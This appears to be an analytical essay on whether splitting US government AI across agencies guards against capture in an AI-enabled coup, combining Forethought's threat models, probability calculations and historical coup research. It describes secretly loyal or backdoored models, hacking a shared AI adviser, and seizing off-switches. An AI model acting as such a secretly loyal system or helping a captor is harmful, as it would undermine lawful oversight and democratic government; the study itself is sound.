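# Fragmented Government AI and the Risk of Capture

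## What fragmented government AI is, and who might capture it

Government AI is fragmented when many government bodies buy, run and command their own systems separately. In the United States, for example, the tax agency, the army, the border police and each large city's police department have their own contracts, work under different laws and answer to different superiors, and no single office operates all of their systems.

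Because government AI is split among separate systems, plausibly nobody could seize all of it and use it as a single tool. Someone who took over the Army's systems would still not control the Treasury's or California's. This protection may be weakening, since governments have begun to adopt shared platforms, pooled data and common purchasing rules across the separate systems.

Dispersion, or fragmentation, is the division just described. Capture means gaining enough working control of government AI to use it to seize or keep power unlawfully. In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this an executive coup and contrasts it with a military coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers send battalions to occupy key buildings and announce over the radio that they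 have won. A self-coup is often more gradual. The head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moves powers into his own office until the old legal order has gone. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the middle of the twentieth century and, in most observers' view, an authoritarian state by 2020. A leader carrying out a self-coup could capture government AI just as gradually, with many steps that look like ordinary administration.

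### Why it matters how many people a plotter needs

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that coups may stop needing thousands of willing people. The claim above would matter little if coups still needed that many.

They start from the old idea that even dictators depend on soldiers to march, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak or strike. This dependence spreads power through a society, and the reluctance of ordinary officials and soldiers to follow unlawful orders has been one of the main checks on rulers. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check, because a leader would no longer have to persuade them. Davidson thinks American soldiers today would give a president very little help with a self-coup, because they are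 loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. He adds that programming military robots to follow the commander-in-chief might be legal under current law.

If many employees, each acting on their own conscience, have been protecting the state, and automation replaces them, then the dispersion of AI across separate systems is one of the few protections left. We still need to find out whether it can substitute for them.

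One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce with overt loyalty to the leader of an institution, meaning that the system is designed to put that person's instructions above law, procedure and everybody else. In one scenario, a military buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival is rising, and the head of state insists that the machines obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an unlawful order. In a civilian scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch, with orders to favour presidential directives and only minimal legal checks. This would be dangerous even without robots, because obedient software in government offices could greatly expand surveillance, censorship and the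 pursuit of opponents. The three authors don't expect such loyalty by default, because courts, legislators and the press would push for systems that follow the law. But they expect leaders to want it, and they expect scrutiny to weaken in a war or an emergency.

Secret loyalty is a different problem, in which a system appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI developer, who could have each generation of models build the loyalty into the next until an army adopts a model that has it without its tests detecting it. This was a long way off in 2025. Developers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was crude and easy to discover, and the training took so much technical work that it would have been very hard to hide from colleagues. Secret loyalty matters for dispersion because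 if twenty agencies ran copies of one model, any loyalty hidden in it would be in all twenty copies.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy that nobody else can match. A head of state might demand such access on grounds of national security, and a chief executive on grounds of productivity. This factor is a problem for the claim under test because it doesn't require the government to have deployed any AI. Separate contracts and commanders don't stop an intruder. Technical differences between systems would slow an intruder down, but Forethought warns that even these could be small. If one developer's AI had designed most military systems in a hurry, with reused software, a handful of vulnerabilities might give access to most of them. Exclusive access also contributes to the other two factors. For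 example, a president with a superior AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

The argument concerns AI far more capable than that of 2025. It assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and the military versions also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges this, along with the wide disagreement over whether and when such systems will arrive. It supports its case with reasoning, invented scenarios and comparisons with past coups. Nobody can give a trustworthy probability for an event that has never happened. The argument is strong on one conditional point, that if AI replaces the people who might refuse to take part, a safeguard is lost unless something else takes its place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a broader paper on the social effects of rapid AI progress,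 also lists takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence among its main dangers, and recommends keeping access to the most advanced AI open to many parties.

A captor might not need all of a government's AI, which is some reason to doubt the words "as one instrument". Davidson told AXRP that a plotter would have enough with 10% of an automated force secretly loyal to him, provided the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup works by convincing every unit that it has already worked, because nobody wants to fight on the losing side. Davidson gave the 10% figure in conversation and didn't derive it from anything, but his reasoning doesn't depend on it. Dispersion only protects against capture if the parts outside the captor's control would act against him, or if he needs something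 from them and they withhold it.

### Three captors

Forethought expects the main danger to come from military officials, the leaders of AI developers and heads of state. Broadening these groups slightly gives three potential captors: a faction inside an agency or armed service, an insider at a supplier, and the head of the executive. Because they start from very different positions, fragmentation could stop one and barely hinder another.

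A faction that controls only part of a government's AI, such as one service's drones or one agency's surveillance tools, has to take over the rest or keep it passive. Separate networks, suppliers and commanders make both harder. The claim that fragmentation hinders capture looks strongest here, though a single shared tool could weaken it. In one Forethought scenario, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice because it is better than its rivals. Even though the army is divided into separate commands, the plotters can hack this system and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

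An insider at a supplier works outside the government, but much of the government may use the supplier's product. The boundary between suppliers matters a lot to this person, while the boundary between two agencies hardly matters if both are customers.

The head of the executive would have to seize the least, because he already has lawful authority over much of what others would have to break into. If he ultimately commands all of a hundred separate systems, they are separate mainly in how they are purchased. A body he doesn't command might stop him, as might an official inside the hierarchy with legal grounds and the nerve to refuse. The protection fragmentation offers against a president therefore depends a good deal on how much of American government he actually commands.

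### Who buys and who commands in the United States

The Constitution divides the national government into Congress, which passes laws and approves spending, the courts, and an executive branch under the president. Nearly all federal AI that could coerce people is in the executive branch. Fifteen departments make up most of that branch, including Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. The attorney general heads Justice and a secretary heads each of the others, all appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. Departments contain agencies with their own chiefs and budgets, such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation inside Justice. Other agencies, called independent agencies, are outside the departments. Some, like the space agency NASA, have a single head who answers to the president. Others, like the Federal Trade Commission, have several members with fixed terms, which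 Congress set to keep them at some distance from the White House.

Agencies generally buy through their own contracting officers, with money that Congress votes for them. But the General Services Administration negotiates purchasing deals that agencies across the government can use, and the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, writes management rules for the executive branch.

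In the military, equipping forces and commanding them are separate jobs. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force belong to the Defense Department (the Coast Guard belongs to Homeland Security). The services recruit, train and equip forces. Combatant commands, such as the one for the Indo-Pacific, direct most operations, and their commanders take orders from the defense secretary and the president. One body may therefore buy a drone and another deploy it, but both answer to the defense secretary. The government's computer systems are divided in a similar way. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on an order about cyber defence, separates national security systems, the Pentagon's information systems and civilian federal systems.

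The fifty states lie outside this hierarchy. Each has its own legislature, courts and budget, and a governor whom the president cannot dismiss. Local governments run most of the country's police forces, and states and cities buy their own AI. The National Guard is a partial exception. It normally serves under the governor, but the president can call it into federal service in circumstances set by Congress.

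### Official names: War, Super Intelligence and the Pentagon's AI office

In current American documents on this subject, "Department of War" means the Defense Department. President Trump introduced the name as a secondary title in Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). Officials may use it in correspondence, public statements and other non-statutory documents, but only Congress can change the legal name. The House passed a defence bill containing the new name in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). In late October the Pentagon was still asking Congress to keep the provision in the final text, according to UA.News' *Pentagon urges Congress to enshrine Department of War name*.

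"Super Intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new official term for AI. It comes from order 14434, which the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) dates to 29 September 2026. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", except where the law prevents it. Existing contracts and regulations stay as they are. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* gives as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set. That definition includes chatbots, fraud detectors and drone targeting software. The official term is therefore much broader than "superintelligence"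 in writing like Forethought's, where the word means AI far beyond human ability. The two meanings could become closer, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, its central AI office, also changed its name. It became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, with its existing programmes unaltered, The Vanguard USA reported. The Pentagon created the office in late 2021 by merging several separate bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Digital Service, and placed it under the department's research and engineering chief in August 2025. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* described that move as part of a drive to unify the military's AI work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put more innovation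 offices under the same official, Emil Michael, and replaced three overlapping oversight groups with one that Michael leads. By law, however, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, reports to the secretary, Breaking Defense noted.

Trump has also formed a coordinating body above the departments, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, among the force's members. A coordinating group does not necessarily control anyone's systems, but this one includes both a Pentagon official and the chairman of a commission that Congress set apart from the White House.

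### Six layers

An organisation chart shows who answers to whom, but not most of the other ways in which two agencies' AI can be connected or separate. Government AI has six layers, and someone trying to capture it could target any of them.

Suppliers and models, meaning the companies that build AI systems and the systems themselves, are at the bottom. America.gov, a public portal for federal services that Trump unveiled in September 2026, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Someone who tampered with either model would have a way into the portal without touching a government computer. Platforms are the services through which employees reach the models. The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, dates from December 2025. Administrators of such a platform can control which models people see and who may log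 in. Networks link sensors, commanders and weapons. The largest American effort is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, which is meant to connect the systems of all the military services and of allies.

Data is a separate layer, because a model with access to tax, health and immigration records can find people that a model with only one of those sets of records would miss. In July 2026, the military gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order to integrate the War Data Platform, ExecutiveGov reported.

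The last two layers are rules and legal authority. Rules determine which AI systems agencies may buy and how they may use them, so a captor who could write a rule requiring every agency to use one model would need to do much less hacking. Legal authority determines who may give orders to whom. For example, a statute keeps the Defense Innovation Unit under the secretary.

A government can be divided in some of these layers and united in others. Two agencies might have different chiefs, budgets and databases but rent the same model from the same company. Nearly all of those divisions would obstruct a mutinous official in one agency, but an engineer at the company who had secretly tampered with the model could affect both agencies despite them. This is part of why Forethought wants militaries to use AI from several developers.

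## How dividing control changes the odds of capture

Splitting a government's AI into more systems can make capture more or less likely, depending largely on how many of the systems a captor needs to control.

Suppose a government has n separate AI systems and a captor needs k of them to seize or keep power. He tries to take all n. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and what happens with one system has no effect on the others. The chance that he gets at least k is then

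P = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i systems out of n. The rest of each term is the probability that he takes exactly those i systems and fails to take the others. Adding the terms from k up to n gives the probability that he takes enough systems.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real government. The values used here, ten systems and a 30% chance of capturing each, are invented and serve only to show how the result changes.

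### Six of ten, or two of ten

If the government runs everything on one shared system, the captor has a 30% chance of capturing it. If there are ten systems and he needs six, his chance drops to about 4.7%. But if he needs only two of the ten, it rises to about 85%, and the government would have been much safer with the single system.

This happens because ten systems give him ten tries. He captures three on average, so he will usually succeed if he needs fewer than three and usually fail if he needs many more. With these inputs, dividing control makes capture less likely only if he needs at least five systems (a 15% chance at five). If he needs four, his chance is 35%, slightly higher than with one system.

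The low thresholds are plausible. Forethought notes that coups have sometimes succeeded with just a few battalions, provided the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening. In an army of a hundred battalions, plotters would have a hundred from which to try to recruit those few.

People who guard nuclear plants have a similar problem. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that this could increase the danger. For example, a single disloyal guard might be enough to let attackers in. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 10% with ten guards and about 39% with fifty.

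### One event that takes everything

So far the ten systems have been unrelated, but one event could take them all. A compromised model that all ten agencies use would do it, and so might a single order from someone with authority over all ten. Reliability engineers, who work out how often a plant's backup equipment will fail together, call this a common cause. Let c be its probability. If it happens, the captor has everything. If it doesn't, he is back to taking systems one at a time:

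P = c + (1 − c) × P(independent)

If c is 10% and capture requires six of the ten, the chance of capture is about 14%, three times the earlier figure. The common cause accounts for 70% of that chance.

| Systems the captor needs, out of ten | Chance without a common cause | Chance with a 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 85% | 87% |
| 4 | 35% | 42% |
| 5 | 15% | 24% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 14% |
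| 7 | 1.1% | 11% |

Securing each system better doesn't help much here. Halving the chance of taking each one, from 30% to 15%, lowers the total chance of capture only from 14% to about 10.1%, because the total can't fall below the 10% chance of the common cause. Halving the chance of the common cause instead lowers the total to 9.5%. If the common cause had a probability of about 27%, a government whose captor needed six of ten systems would be no safer than one with a single shared system.

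Sagan listed common causes, which he called common-mode errors, among three ways that extra guards can backfire. The others were shirking, where guards leave the work to each other, and overcompensation, where people who feel better protected take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated adding guards to a simplified security system and supported two of Sagan's three ideas, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the mechanism works as Sagan described under simple assumptions, but it isn't evidence about any real guard force, let alone government AI.

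The formula assumes one common cause that affects every system. A real government would more likely have several that overlap. For example, an agency might share a model with five others and a cloud provider with a different three. Suppose ten agencies, each with its own head and its own contract, rent AI from two suppliers. If the captor can get in only through a supplier, he has at most two obstacles to get past. Suppose also that he has a 30% chance with each supplier. If one supplier serves six agencies and the other serves four, he needs only the larger, so his chance is 30%, the same as with one shared system. If each serves five, he needs both, and his chance is 9%.

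Forethought warns that buying autonomous weapons from several manufacturers doesn't protect an army if all of them use one developer's AI to design their products, since that developer could subvert every design.

An insider at a shared supplier and a president who commands all ten systems each start with a way to compromise several systems at once. A faction in one agency starts with only its own system. Having that one raises its chance of capturing six of the ten from 4.7% to about 10%, still well below the 30% it would have against a single shared system.

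### What the rest of the government does

Dividing control protects a government if a captor needs most of the systems, the systems are independent, and the bodies he hasn't captured can and would act against him. The last condition strongly affects the first, because the number of systems he needs depends on how many bodies will oppose him.

Suppose all ten systems are equally powerful, and the captor wins if he holds more of them than act against him. If every system he hasn't taken acts, he needs six, and his chance of winning is 4.7%. If half of those systems act, he needs four, and his chance is 35%. If one in five acts, he needs two, and his chance is 85%. If none acts, he needs only one, and his chance is 97%. This last case restates Davidson's remark about a loyal 10% and an idle 90% in the model's terms.

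The systems did not change between the 4.7% and 97% figures, and the number of suppliers, contracts and passwords stayed the same. This is a reason to doubt any argument that infers safety solely from a list of government systems that looks fragmented.

It also means that many systems shouldn't count towards the ten. An agency that runs a chatbot for benefit claims has its own AI, but it can't stop a drone unit from surrounding a legislature. The agency could matter if the captor needed its records or payments and its staff withheld them, but otherwise he could ignore it.

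Forethought suggests some arrangements that would make resistance more likely. AI systems from rival developers could monitor each other in high-stakes settings, though this is impossible if one developer is far ahead of the rest. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. Or a large group of weapons could act together but accept major orders only after several people had approved them. In that last design, n and k in the formula count people, and the threshold applies within a single system.

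### Unequal systems and patient captors

The model has ten equal systems, but no government is divided that way. Suppose one system, perhaps the army's, is worth as much as five of the other nine, and the captor needs more than half of the total value. He can win with the large system and any three small ones. His chance of winning is about 16%, more than three times his chance when he needed more than half of ten equal systems.

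Captors can also look for weak targets. Suppose two of the ten systems are badly defended and fall 90% of the time, while the other eight fall 15% of the time. The average is still 30%, but if the captor needs any two systems, his chance rises from 85% to 94%. He would have an 81% chance even if he attacked only the weak pair. If he needs six, though, his chance falls from 4.7% to 1.8%, because he must get past at least four of the better-defended systems. A few neglected agencies are therefore a serious problem mainly when a captor needs only a small share of the systems.

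Dividing control might itself create neglected agencies. A small office may not be able to afford the security staff that a central service could, so splitting one system into ten might make each one easier to capture. If the chance of capturing each system rose from 30% to 50%, a captor who needed six of the ten would succeed 38% of the time, compared with 30% for the single system. The security argument for consolidation depends largely on this possibility.

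Time is the assumption I'd—

on balance—question first, because in the model the captor tries every system once and then stops. A leader carrying out a self-coup can come back next year. If he keeps what he has taken, and a failed attempt costs him nothing, his chance of holding six of ten rises from 4.7% after one round to 40% after two and 77% after three.

Failed attempts usually have consequences, such as exposure, so dividing control helps in a way the formula leaves out. If each attempt carries a 20% chance of exposure, a captor with one target stays hidden 80% of the time, while a captor who has to make six attempts stays hidden only 26% of the time. But exposure only stops the captor if somebody reacts to it, and a self-coup made of ordinary-looking appointments and contracts may give people little to react to.

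### Capturing and blocking

With some systems, a captor only needs to keep others from using them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can have control at one level and lack it at another, and disruption alone can make them lose control without anyone else gaining it. The paper is about AI disrupting human control, but the distinction also applies to coups. A plotter who jams an army's command network deprives the government of the army's use without gaining command of it himself.

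Blocking some systems reduces the number a captor needs to control. If he takes two of ten systems and disables seven, the one that remains is outnumbered. Forethought describes a president who does roughly this, hacking many military systems at once, shutting some down and using the rest to impose martial law. Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch on autonomous weapons, which humans could use to stop a coup. But someone who gained control of the switches could turn off the weapons that would have resisted him, so control of the switches would need to be divided too.

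Defenders can also block a captor by keeping their systems out of his hands. If he needs six of ten systems, any five that he doesn't control will stop him, and the people running them don't have to agree on a plan or even talk to each other. But if he doesn't need anything they have, they must act against him, which is harder when control is divided.

The bodies that haven't been captured may not notice in time. A strange login at the Treasury and another at Homeland Security can look like two small incidents until someone compares them. Even after noticing, each body has to guess what the others will do. Davidson told AXRP that a third of an army can't beat the other two thirds if those two thirds all know they are on the same side. But a tenth might beat a majority that privately supports the government, because members of the majority can't safely ask each other where they stand.

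The same uncertainty can hold plotters back. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models an army as many officers who want to join a coup only if others join. Once a regime has survived earlier attempts, the officers all know it is fairly strong, and even unhappy ones may stay out of a coup because they expect everyone else to. This protects an old and stable government until something convinces its officers that the others have already switched sides.

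Resistance can therefore also fail from a common cause. Suppose a captor holds two systems and the government needs at least two of the other eight to act. If each acted independently with a 30% chance, at least two would act about 74% of the time. If each waits for another to move first, the chance could be close to zero, and one believable announcement that the coup has succeeded could stop all eight from acting. A shared warning channel would help the eight compare what they see and agree on a response, but they would all rely on it, and a captor who took it over could tell them that nothing was wrong.

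## What divided security forces have done in past coups

There is no record of anyone seizing a government through its AI. Coups against governments that had deliberately divided their armed forces offer the closest evidence on whether the parts a plotter hasn't captured will resist. Rulers have often kept a presidential guard, militarised police force or militia outside the regular military's chain of command, hoping that it would fight any soldiers who turned on them. Political scientists call this counterbalancing.

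Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) used data on many countries' security forces and sixteen case studies to test whether counterbalancing, or setting up security forces to check one another, protects rulers from coups. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. But those rulers didn't face fewer attempts, and creating a new security force increased the odds of an attempt in the following year.

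De Bruin's 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, extends the argument. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and press reports to work out who supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed each security force in 110 countries over fifty years. She included rulers who counterbalanced and fell. Many earlier studies had looked mainly at those who survived, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing had saved them.

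De Bruin counts a force as a counterweight only if it reports to the regime independently of the military and has access to the places a coup would target, as she explained in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* (2020). This is a much stricter test than having separate equipment. The US Army and Navy buy different systems, but neither would count as a counterweight to the other, because both belong to the regular military. Her results are therefore evidence about separate command, and we can learn little from them about separate purchasing.

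The finding that new forces provoke coup attempts is less certain than the finding about success. Soldiers may attempt a coup because they resent a new rival, but a ruler who already fears a coup is also more likely to create a new force. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule out this second explanation, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services increased the risk of an attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Her case comparisons only partly fit this pattern. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived, while Mali's ruler created a militia and was overthrown. But Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah was also overthrown, and he had created a presidential guard.

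Gutmann, a University of Hamburg researcher who reviewed the book, wanted to see whether its results on coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing. His own research had left him unimpressed by counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups.

### Why some soldiers fight back

An older explanation was that divided forces make a plot hard to coordinate. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), for example, predicted that counterbalancing would work this way. Officers in a single army can meet without arousing suspicion, but the heads of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters may have to launch a coup without knowing who will join.

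De Bruin thinks difficulty in coordinating matters much less than a separate force's reason to resist. A guard or police force that owes its position to the current ruler could lose it under the next one. The plotters might promise to leave the force alone, but this is hard to believe because the ousted leader could later use it to fight his way back. Its members may therefore do better by fighting now. In the sixteen coup attempts she examined closely, twelve of which failed, the threat of resistance was a much more prominent cause than coordination problems.

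Sixteen cases is a small sample, and it includes only coups that were attempted, so it misses any plots that coordination obstacles stopped earlier. If obstacles stopped many plots, counterbalanced rulers should face fewer attempts, but De Bruin found that they don't. Coordination problems may prevent some attempts while resentment causes others, leaving the total about the same. Even so, her two findings together make it hard to argue that counterbalancing works mainly by obstructing coordination.

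For AI, this separates incompatible systems from organizations with opposing interests, though both look like fragmentation. Suppose the army and a border force fly drones with incompatible software, and a general wants to use both fleets in a coup. The incompatibility will slow him down because he has to find people who can operate the other fleet, or engineers who can connect the two, though a sufficiently capable AI might do that engineering for him. But it doesn't give anyone in the border force a reason to stop him. If the border force's officers expect him to disband them, they have a reason to fight even if their drones are identical to the army's.

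The officers would also need drones that still worked. If both fleets ran on one compromised model, the officers' motives for resisting wouldn't help much. A government that wants dispersion to protect it therefore needs separate bodies that have something to lose from a coup and have tools the plotters can't switch off. Buying from different suppliers can help with the tools, but it doesn't give those bodies a reason to resist.

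### Kenya, 1982

Kenya is one of the cases where De Bruin thinks counterbalancing affected the outcome. President Daniel arap Moi ran an authoritarian one-party state, and rumours of a coup had spread through Nairobi by the summer of 1982. According to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's page *Kenya*, it was reportedly an open secret that at least two coups were in advanced planning, with support far beyond the air force and the university.

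The rebels were from the air force, and their leader, Hezekiah Ochuka, was only a senior private. They had taken Eastleigh air base by about 3am on 1 August, according to The Citizen's *Secrets of 1982 coup that shook Kenya*. They also abducted a well-known broadcaster, Mambo Mbotela, from his house. By 6am he was announcing the coup on the Voice of Kenya, and the rebels had declared that a "National Redemption Council" had toppled Moi.

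The coup attempt by members of Kenya's air force failed. Outside the air force, Moi had the General Service Unit, which University of Pennsylvania's *Kenya -- Defense* describes as a paramilitary force for use in political and civil disturbances. Army soldiers also helped defeat the mutineers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Most of Kenyan Air Force arrested in coup attempt* reported that the authorities soon had about 3,000 people under arrest, including 2,000 of the air force's roughly 2,500 men.

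Kenya's army and air force belonged to the same military, so the army's resistance wasn't counterbalancing in De Bruin's sense. It does suggest that an ordinary division between services can help when a plot starts low down in one of them. A faction that has captured one service's AI would be in roughly that position. The division would have helped less against a plot led by the defence minister.

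### Guarding the leader

*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines whether plotters capture the leader, using data on 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. With other factors at their median values, plotters who captured the leader had about an 84% chance of success, compared with about 25% for those who didn't. Presidential guards made capture much less likely. Plotters captured the leader about 56% of the time if he had no such guard and 28% of the time if he had one.

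If guards affect the outcome only by preventing capture, these figures imply that a guard lowers a coup's chance of success from about 58% to 42%. This is a rough estimate that combines results from two statistical models.

Matthews contrasts a failed coup in South Vietnam in 1960 with a successful one in Bangladesh in 1975. In South Vietnam, rebels surrounded President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace, seized broadcast stations and closed the airport. Diem's guard kept them out of the palace long enough for two loyal divisions to reach Saigon. In Bangladesh, President Mujib had built a well-funded militia of 30,000 men, separate from the army, as a counterweight to it, but he had no presidential guard. Two army battalions moved on the capital before dawn, besieged the militia in its stations, where it could not protect Mujib, and killed him in his house.

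Matthews found no statistically significant link between the number of counterweight forces and coup success. This doesn't necessarily contradict De Bruin, because the analysis controlled for whether plotters captured the leader, which would hide any protection that works by preventing capture. The data on counterweights also covered fewer attempts. But the result is another reason not to judge a government's safety by counting its separate bodies. In government AI, it may matter more whether an independent body guards the few points from which someone could command many systems, such as the accounts that can issue orders across a whole network.

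The guard also has to be loyal. Matthews excluded attempts that the presidential guard had helped to plan, so the 28% figure applies only to guards that weren't part of the plot. In Benin in December 2025, the Republican Guard fought plotters at President Patrice Talon's residence, according to AFP's *'Several' deaths in thwarted Benin coup* (2025). The plotters' leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, had served in Talon's protection detail and commanded a National Guard battalion, Africanews (2025) reported. He knew the president's security from the inside, much as a former administrator would know a government's AI platform.

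### What officers expect each other to do

Tigri's men announced on national television that they had removed Talon, but they had lost by that afternoon. Such announcements are central to Singh's argument in *Seizing Power*, the source of Davidson's remark about a loyal 10% of an army. Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that coups are coordination games, rather than battles won by the stronger side or something like elections won by the more popular side. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him as saying that everyone has "an incentive to do what others are doing". Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that they had sided with the likely winner, whatever their political beliefs.

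The side with more soldiers can lose. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's account of the 1991 Soviet coup. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

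I think Singh's and De Bruin's accounts are more compatible than they seem. They appear to conflict because a separate force that simply joined the likely winner would be no protection. Most officers can live under either government, so they wait to see who is winning. A force that expects the new rulers to disband it has less reason to wait, and once it starts shooting, the plotters can't easily claim that everyone has joined them. But such a force can still give up if the outcome looks settled. In the Dominican Republic, the government had organised the National Police as a counterweight to the military, but after army plotters arrested President Reid Cabral in 1965, some of the police joined the rebels and others took off their uniforms and disappeared into the crowds.

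Technical separation is more useful here than in the drone example. In 2016, plotters in Turkey took over a major television station and broadcast that they had won, but President Erdoğan reached the country through an aide's phone. Orbach concludes that one broadcast is no longer enough in a country with many channels. The shared AI adviser in Forethought's coup scenario would again give plotters a single channel to control, much as a radio station once did. Separate information systems wouldn't make officials braver, but would let them find out that the coup hadn't succeeded yet.

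Orbach also doubts that expectations explain everything, and seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, young officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and senior generals were divided over whether to support them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. His authority settled the matter, and a leader who attempts a self-coup already has some authority of that kind.

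### Limits of the comparison

De Bruin's evidence comes from countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has, and many countries that have had coups are poor or authoritarian. When Hamilton College asked her in November 2020 about President Trump's refusal to accept his election defeat, she said that a coup would need the military's backing and that the military had professional ethics against interfering in politics. She didn't point to American counterweights. If she was right, the main safeguard was the attitude of people in one large organisation, which is the kind of safeguard Forethought fears losing to automation.

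A more serious problem with applying De Bruin's findings to a president is that counterbalancing protects whoever is in office. Moi's General Service Unit defended a one-party state, and a ruler who planned a self-coup and expected the army to refuse would want a force that reports directly to him. De Bruin's book and Matthews' data both cover traditional military coups and exclude self-coups, so neither shows how often divided forces have stopped a leader from seizing more power. Surviving a coup can even help a leader do so. After the failed attempt in Turkey, Erdoğan purged the military and public service, arrested opponents and closed media organisations.

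Dividing an army weakens it, and resistance to a coup can also lead to civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts rarely become civil wars, but that they are more likely to when a separate armed force counterbalances the army. The Dominican Republic's 1963 coup was bloodless, but the 1965 attempt became a civil war. Two government bodies with autonomous weapons could escalate in the same way, perhaps faster than anyone could negotiate.

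Unlike the soldiers in these cases, a drone fleet has no jobs, comrades or futures to protect. It will defend the government only if its commanders decide to use it that way, or if its developers have trained it to refuse unlawful orders. If 2,000 machines under one commander replace a guard of 2,000 people, the organisation chart may still show a separate force. But the incentive to resist that De Bruin found would then depend on that commander, and a plotter who could never have bribed the whole guard might be able to bribe one person.

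## Separate agencies, shared suppliers

Every year, US federal agencies send the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) a list of the ways they use AI. The combined list is the best public measure of how dispersed federal AI is. It grew by nearly 70% in a year, from 2,133 uses in 2024 (FedScoop, *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*) to about 3,600 from some 40 agencies in 2025 (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Health and Human Services has the most uses, 447, followed by NASA with 425 and Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice with more than 300 each. These five account for just over half of the list, while eleven small agencies have 60 uses between them, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

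The growth figure probably overstates how quickly agencies took up AI. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, after it started including research and development, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use hadn't changed much. Without NASA in either year, the increase is about 51%, and part of that may come from clearer OMB instructions. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave a much higher figure, 105%, because it used a smaller 2024 count of 1,757.

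Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses whose stage agencies reported were still in pilot or earlier stages. Agencies rated 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision that seriously affects people. Nearly half of those are at Veterans Affairs, including a tool that summarises clinical data. A captor would care more about the 256 uses that support law enforcement at Justice and Homeland Security, and the high-impact label is a poor guide to these. Justice removed nine law enforcement uses from the high-risk category between 2024 and 2025, often on the grounds that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

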